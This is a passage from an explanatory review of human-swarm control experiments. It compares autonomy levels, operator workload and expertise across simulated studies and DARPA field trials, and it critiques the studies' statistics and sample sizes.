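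Shared coverage is close to supplementation, because the player's input adds to what the drones would do anyway. Sixteen people completed all the conditions in random order, in a densely built city and a more open one. Eight were novices, who had played video games for less than 1,000 hours, and eight were experienced players.

Novices scored highest with fully autonomous drone coverage, and lower with shared coverage than with user coverage. However, the only significant difference was between autonomous coverage and waypoint control (p = 0.04), and the type of control had no significant effect on novices overall (p = 0.12). Experienced players did slightly better with shared coverage, but the overall effect was not significant (p = 0.07).

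The main evidence that the two groups responded differently is also weaker than it appears. Popović and colleagues report a test statistic of 8.82 with four degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.017, but that statistic corresponds to a p-value of 0.066, so one of the numbers must be wrong. It is reasonable to think that novices need more autonomy, but the evidence comes from only eight people and a test whose result is uncertain.

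The results for effort are clearer. Players gave significantly fewer commands with shared coverage than with user coverage or waypoint control, and shared coverage was the only arrangement they rated significantly easier than having no drones. The researchers did not measure workload beyond this rating. An earlier paper on the control method, *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), argued that an operator would not need to manage each robot constantly, and described plans to test mental load in virtual reality. The 2023 study left the mental load of each kind of control to future work.

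The study used three drones, far fewer than the 50 robots usually required for a collective, and the drones did not choose among sites. It is more useful as evidence about operators who are busy with something else.

### Foraging and casualty search

The 2018 foraging experiment by Nam and colleagues compared manual, mixed and fully autonomous control. As with Cody's M3, the people who made all the choices did best. But here, sharing control with the search algorithm did not noticeably reduce workload, so mixed control had neither of the advantages that M2 teams had over M3.

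People also tended to prefer the lower levels of autonomy, and they changed the level when their trust in the swarm was low. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the same three levels, found that people based their decisions mainly on the swarm's physical characteristics, because they could not clearly see how well it was doing the task. Operators' preferences and opinions therefore can't replace a count of correct decisions or targets found.

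Hunt, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming*, describe a simulated search for casualties. By default, five drones fly to 12 possible casualties, and an algorithm decides which drone goes where. A drone's picture of its target becomes sharper as it approaches. A person can classify the target early, so the drone can skip the rest of the trip, or let the drone finish the trip and classify the target itself.

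The paper compares each user's score with that of the same drones working alone, and says this demonstrates that untrained people can improve the swarm. But it presents the simulator without reporting the number of participants or any scores, so it explains how to run the comparison but gives no evidence of a gain. It also doesn't include a version in which the person assigns every drone.

The score is the number of correct classifications per minute, calculated by multiplying classifications per minute by accuracy. In an invented example, drones that classify ten targets correctly in five minutes would score 2.0. If a person sped them up to 15 targets in the same time but got three wrong, the team would score 2.4. If one of those three errors was dismissing a casualty, the team would still score higher than the drones alone, despite the worse outcome.

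### What field exercises have tested

The largest field trials come from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that tested swarms at military training sites built like towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. At the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, two trained commanders took turns running missions with small ground robots and drones. Each wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table.

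The researchers estimated the commanders' workload continuously, combining measurements of mental, spoken, auditory and physical activity with a model of visual load. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% (about 390) fell in the range they classed as overload, but the commanders still completed their missions. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* reports that commanders also described their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes.

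These are better conditions for judging workload than a 20-minute trial with students, because robots lost their radio connection, simulated explosives disabled some of them, and the commander could not see the town directly. But two people who had trained on the system are a very small sample, and several of the people who built the system also evaluated it.

The exercise also provides little evidence about shared decisions. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and a central dispatcher turned it into instructions for individual robots. If the commander named no robots, the dispatcher picked suitable ones nearby. The robots planned their own routes but formed no collective opinion for the commander to add to or overrule. The exercise included no comparison with an uncommanded swarm, so it can't show how much the commander contributed.

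*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second team that also tested feasibility in the same exercise, in this case whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

In another DARPA programme, in which robots explored tunnels and caves, a supervisor caught the robots' mistakes in the field. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a fleet designed to run with very little human input. At the team's first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong type or location for the objects they found. The designers then gave the supervisor more ways to intervene. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, and further changes to the interface reduced it. The robots were too few to make up a collective, but the account supports having a person check reports before anyone acts on them.

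### Experiments from 2026

Recent experiments have revealed more about workload than about shared decisions. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* compares two ways of controlling a robot "sheepdog" in virtual reality. Twenty-four people tried to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen within 90 seconds. They either steered the robot with a joystick or gave it one of four commands (circle left, circle right, drive the flock forward, or stop) and let it work out its own path from the shape of the flock.

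People penned an average of 20 agents with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also reported a lower workload with the commands, 9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale. Even so, ten of the 24 preferred the joystick. Fourteen suggested combining the two, and some wanted to be able to take over when the flock split or the helper circled too closely.

The researchers infer that the commands made performance more robust when the flock was loose and hard to control. Their own analysis gives little support for this, because the benefit did not differ significantly between tight and loose flocks (p = 0.13). They also did not test a helper that chose its own commands. The twofold gain therefore shows the value of automating the movements, but not how much the human's choice of commands added.

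In 2026, Hunt and colleagues studied how a swarm's size affects the person watching it. In two online experiments with 34 people in total, participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. When a swarm had just shrunk by two drones, they tended to rate their workload the same or higher than when it had been the same size all along. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. These effects faded with larger changes.

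The drones made no decisions in this task, and the researchers point out that a system could detect a missing robot automatically. Still, the result is another reason for evaluators to vary the order of their conditions. If a rating depends partly on what the person has just been doing, workload scores for a version that always comes last, like M3, are hard to interpret.

In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026), a language model helps the operator plan a swarm's tasks. The researchers tested 18 volunteers, comparing experts and non-experts under manual and assisted planning, using NASA-TLX, a usability questionnaire and physiological measurements. Operators' physiological responses were steadier when the swarm could carry out a task immediately, and showed signs of greater pressure when a plan failed and they had to return to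 the language model. An average over a whole mission could miss these peaks in pressure, which may matter most if several plans fail together.

### Why task, expertise and pressure change the answer

Part of the difference between these studies comes from what the operator could see. Cody's map showed the estimated value of every reported target, so an operator could often find the best one by comparing shades of green. This made it fairly easy for an operator who made every choice to do well. In the virtual city, a sighting stayed on the map for only three seconds, and the player had to keep running. The danger might have moved by the time the player had traced new routes for the drones.

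The quality of the robots' own decisions matters just as much. In Nam's experiment, handing control to a weak search algorithm reduced the number of targets found. Teams did better with M2 because it already got most difficult decisions right, so the operator needed to correct it less often. If human control improves results in a study, the main reason may be that the robots' algorithm was poor.

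Expertise seems to matter most when the operator has a lot to correct. Cody and colleagues tested how well participants could mentally rotate objects. Higher scores were associated with more correct choices in difficult decisions with M1 (correlation 0.36), but the researchers found no such relationship with M2 or M3. The experienced players in the virtual city may have gained from shared coverage for a similar reason, since they were used to reasoning quickly about characters that act on their own. But years of gaming are only a rough proxy for training with a particular collective, and novices might catch up with more practice.

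Operators can be under pressure from the collective or from their other work, and the two may favour different arrangements. An operator has to act quickly when the collective is about to commit. If the operator is busy with other work, M3 would be left waiting for orders, while M2 would carry on and probably choose well without them.

None of these experiments varied pressure while keeping the task and the robots the same. An evaluator could do this by repeating Cody's three versions and adding a second task, such as answering radio messages, in half of the trials. If the argument above is right, the second task should slow M3 the most, make M1 less accurate in difficult decisions, and affect M2 less.
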